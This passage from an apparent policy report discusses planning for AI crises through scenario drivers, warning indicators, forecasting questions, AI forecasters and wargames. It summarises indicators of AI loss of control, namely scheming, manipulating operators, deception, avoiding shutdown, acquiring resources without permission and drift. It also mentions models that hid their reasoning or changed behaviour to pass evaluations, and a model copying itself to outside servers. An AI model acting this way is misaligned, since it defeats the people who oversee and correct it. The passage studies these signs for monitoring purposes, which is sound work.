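This one miss is very weak evidence about how much the drivers cover overall. CFG chose them to describe possible worlds, not to list events, and cryptography is an appealing test case because it came as a surprise. Someone who had started from the growth in AI use would have found that the drivers covered it. One miss in one attempt is compatible with any recall from 0 to about 97%. To estimate recall to within ten percentage points, assessors would need around 100 events, picked by a rule set in advance, such as every AI incident above a certain severity during 2026.

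Adding the missing driver takes little work. Suppose the new question is whether AI breaks widely used cryptography before most of the internet has replaced it. The number of combinations doubles from 512 to 1,024, but the team needs only 36 new pair judgments on top of the original 144, which takes about half an hour at a minute each. A cross-impact matrix would need 72 new scores on top of 288. The team can keep the old judgments unless the news has changed the reasons for them.

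Updating the set is even quicker when a driver's outcome becomes known. If AI research becomes automated, 42 of the 210 combinations that survived the original filter can be dropped immediately. The stories take longer to revise because someone has to work out which ones the change affects. For example, a war between the US and China would go very differently if one side could read the other's messages.

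### Watching for warning signs

Somebody still has to notice that a driver has changed. Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning, in which analysts write down in advance what they would expect to see if a threat were growing, and then look for it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, apply the method to AI. They call a behaviour that could signal trouble an "indicator" and a documented case of it an "indication". There are seven indicators:

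- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to comply;
- manipulation, which includes exploiting vulnerable users, manipulating operators and working with other AI systems to get round human control;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that worked in training but does harm in new situations;
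- drift, in which a system gradually loses its alignment after release.

The report also defines warning levels, from 0 to 5.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
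| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections don't work, and harm is large |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find that all seven indicators have already appeared. Several of the findings they collect concern deception, so by these definitions the world is at level 2 or higher. How much higher depends on whether level 4 requires all four of its conditions or only one. If one is enough, the experiments in which models hid their reasoning or changed their behaviour to get past an evaluation arguably already qualify. If all four are required, level 4 may be far off. A ministry would have to decide how many conditions are required before tying any action to the scale.

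An indicator is useful only if it appears much more often when a crisis is coming than when one isn't. Suppose a ministry gives a serious loss-of-control crisis a 5% chance over the next two years. Deception in laboratory tests might appear in 80% of the futures that lead to a crisis and 60% of those that don't. Seeing such deception should raise the ministry's estimate only to about 6.6%. A released model copying itself to outside servers might appear in 40% of the futures that lead to a crisis but only 2% of the others. Seeing that should raise the estimate from 5% to about 51%, even though most crises would happen without such copying.

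These percentages are invented, and few people could agree on real ones. But even rough guesses help separate signs that justify alerting a minister urgently from signs that are already common. The absence of a sign is less informative, especially for scheming, because a system that schemes well leaves little evidence.

Indicators can also show which scenario the world is moving towards. CFG projects the size of the largest training run in each of its scenarios. By the end of 2026, the projections for takeoff and plateau differ by a factor of at least 2.5, which outsiders could probably detect. The projections for diplomacy and an arms race differ by less than 10% because their growth rates are almost the same. To tell those two apart, planners need to watch negotiations and military budgets instead.

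### From scenario to forecasting question and back

RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have proposed a more general procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. It turns scenarios into questions that forecasters can answer, then uses the answers to revise the scenarios. The following example, with invented details, shows how its five steps might work for the cryptography threat.

1. The organisers agree on the issue, the time horizon and who will use the results. A finance ministry wants to know whether to pay banks to replace their cryptography early, and looks ahead to the end of 2028.
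2. A team writes scenarios and breaks them down. In one of them, criminals steal an AI company's method and empty bank accounts before most banks have switched. One driver is how long the method stays secret. A subdriver is whether others discover it independently, and a signal of that would be an announcement by a third developer. The signal then becomes a resolvable question: "Will a third AI developer announce before 1 July 2027 that its AI has found a weakness in widely used cryptography?"
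3. The team arranges the questions on a map under their signals and drivers and decides which matter most. The map might reveal six questions about AI companies and none about how fast banks are switching.
4. Forecasters' probabilities and reasons go back into the scenarios. If a question resolves in a way that few people expected, the team re-examines the assumptions behind it.
5. The team briefs the minister in time for the budget, and the cycle begins again.

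Most signals make poor questions because no answer would change what anyone does, so the procedure filters questions by their "value of information". The ministry can calculate this in a simple case. Suppose early replacement would cost an extra $2 billion but would prevent a $40 billion loss if the scenario happened. Early replacement is worth paying for if the scenario's probability is above 5%. The current estimate is 4%, so the ministry waits.

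Suppose there is a 30% chance that a third developer makes the announcement, and that it would raise the scenario's probability to 9%. (Without an announcement, the probability would fall to about 1.9%, which keeps the average at 4%.) After an announcement, the ministry would pay for early replacement and gain $1.6 billion on average, which is 9% of $40 billion, minus the $2 billion cost. With a 30% chance of that gain, learning whether the announcement happens is worth about $480 million, provided the ministry can still act in time. A question that could move the estimate only between 3.5% and 4.5% is worth nothing for this decision, because early replacement would cost more than it saves on average even at 4.5%.

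If the announcement came in May 2027, both the story and the probability would need revising. Criminals would no longer have to steal the method, because others could evidently find it for themselves. The priority would shift from guarding the original toward helping banks to switch.

The value-of-information filter addresses a weakness of the forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, those tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over questions that were relevant to policy. The procedure could also reduce the inflated probabilities that Tetlock found in his scenario exercises, if the forecasters see only the questions and not the vivid stories behind them.

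However, the procedure is still exploratory, and no controlled trial of it seems to exist. It starts from scenarios that someone has already written, so it does little to find missing ones unless a surprising answer makes the team look again. In the example, the 9% is both the least certain number and the most important. It is a judgment about how likely the crisis is if a third developer makes the announcement, and nobody can check it unless that happens.

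### Can AI forecasters answer thousands of questions?

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which carried out RAND's side of this work, has since closed. RAND's online archive of the initiative contains 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people over seven seasons, but only 409 questions. A set of 200 scenarios with ten questions each would need 2,000 questions, about five times as many, and someone would have to keep updating the answers.

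AI forecasters could make these updates. An AI forecaster is usually a leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). Hiring a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). At an assumed $10 per AI forecast, updating 2,000 questions every month for a year would cost $240,000. Putting the same questions to human teams once, at $3,000 per question, would cost $6 million.

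The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points a year earlier. The published significance test implies a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 6 points for the bots to about 6.5 for the professionals, so either group could still be modestly better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result on a separate benchmark.

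Choosing the right bots matters, because a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Wilson also found that four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

There are good reasons to doubt that this success extends to rare crises. In the spring round, Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions, all due to resolve between January and May 2026. Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that such short-term questions limit the conclusions anyone can draw. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the point is fair. A new kind of AI crisis also has no historical rate, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, considers AI's main advantage to be its speed in finding such rates and analysing them in detail.

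A scenario such as an escaped model has no market price. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for some of its questions, and according to *The copier line*, an analysis of those results, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it. An AI can therefore do well on such questions by staying close to the market price, but that would not help it forecast an escaped model.

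Tournaments are also a poor test of small probabilities. Suppose an AI gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events whose true chance is 3%. About one time in five, no more than one of them will happen, and the forecasts will look accurate. Even over many such questions, the error adds only 0.0004 to the average Brier score, too little to affect most rankings. Yet a ministry that multiplied the 1% by the size of the loss would underestimate the expected loss by a factor of three.

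Forecasts by human crowds may have a related problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that covered about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, so good average calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration on the questions a crisis planner cares about most.

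AI progress has been especially hard to predict. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. A single surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because one in 20 such events should happen, but there are others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

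About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI also did significantly worse on conditional questions, like the one behind the 9%, than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, experts there expect gradual improvement and still rate AI below the top superforecasters, though a proper measurement is some months away.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer a planner's question. For example, banks that replace their cryptography early may suffer less fraud mainly because they are better run, but the ministry needs to know what effect early replacement itself would have. The institute is studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. The real world is much harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment could show how much accuracy AI loses when it moves from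 one type of question to another.

For now, AI forecasters seem well worth using for signals that resolve within months, such as whether a regulator sets a deadline or a company reports an incident. After six months, a ministry with 2,000 such questions would have a useful record of how accurate its forecaster is on the kinds of questions the ministry asks. Putting a probability on each of 2,000 crises would be just as easy, but the numbers would look far more reliable than they are, and one model's mistakes would likely affect all of them.

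De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that a single probability is hard for decision-makers to act on unless they also know the reasoning behind it and what would change it. An AI forecaster can write out its reasons for every question, and these may help planners more than extra precision in the probability would.

### Joining forecasts with games

Wargames produce many reasons and reactions but no dependable probabilities, so forecasts are a natural addition to them. According to Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026), a discussion page about a RAND paper of that name, combining the two can strengthen decisions, learning and strategic assessment in US defence organisations. Stebbins and colleagues make a similar proposal for intelligence analysts, and stress that forecasting should add to established techniques rather than replace them.

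The idea of using games for forecasting is over 50 years old. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, another RAND paper, called its potential unrealised because too many basic questions were still open, including how to validate a game. Some specialists think the aim is mistaken. Charles Edward Gehrke, quoted in CDR Salamander's *The Use and Abuse of War Games* (2026), argues in the *Naval War College Review* that people keep judging wargames as forecasting instruments, a standard the games are "structurally unsuited to meet". He thinks games teach people to recognise threats.

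Green's role-plays predicted the outcomes of real disputes about twice as well as unaided judgment, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. Gehrke's argument may still hold for full wargames, but a combined approach can use them only to identify what to forecast and have forecasters estimate the probabilities.

In a game about the cryptography scenario, for example, players representing the banks might decide to close the payment system for a weekend while they replace their software. If nobody had considered this before, the organisers could ask forecasters, "Will any central bank publish a plan for a temporary shutdown of payments before 1 January 2028?" They could also ask how likely a real finance minister would be to approve the closure, and compare the answer with what the players did.

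Forecasts can improve the game too. If forecasters give a 30% chance that a foreign government finds the same weakness within six months, the umpire can roll a ten-sided die and let it happen on a one, two or three. But the game should start with the crisis under way, and forecasts should guide only what follows. If the umpire rolled for a crisis with a 1% probability, the players would have nothing to respond to in about 99 games out of 100.

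Organisers could test whether games improve forecasts without waiting for a catastrophe. They could ask forecasters 100 questions that resolve within a year, then randomly assign half the forecasters to read the record of a game and the other half to read an ordinary briefing of the same length. Both groups would then forecast again. If the group that read the game record improved more, the game helped. If that group became more confident but no more accurate, the vivid story probably misled them.
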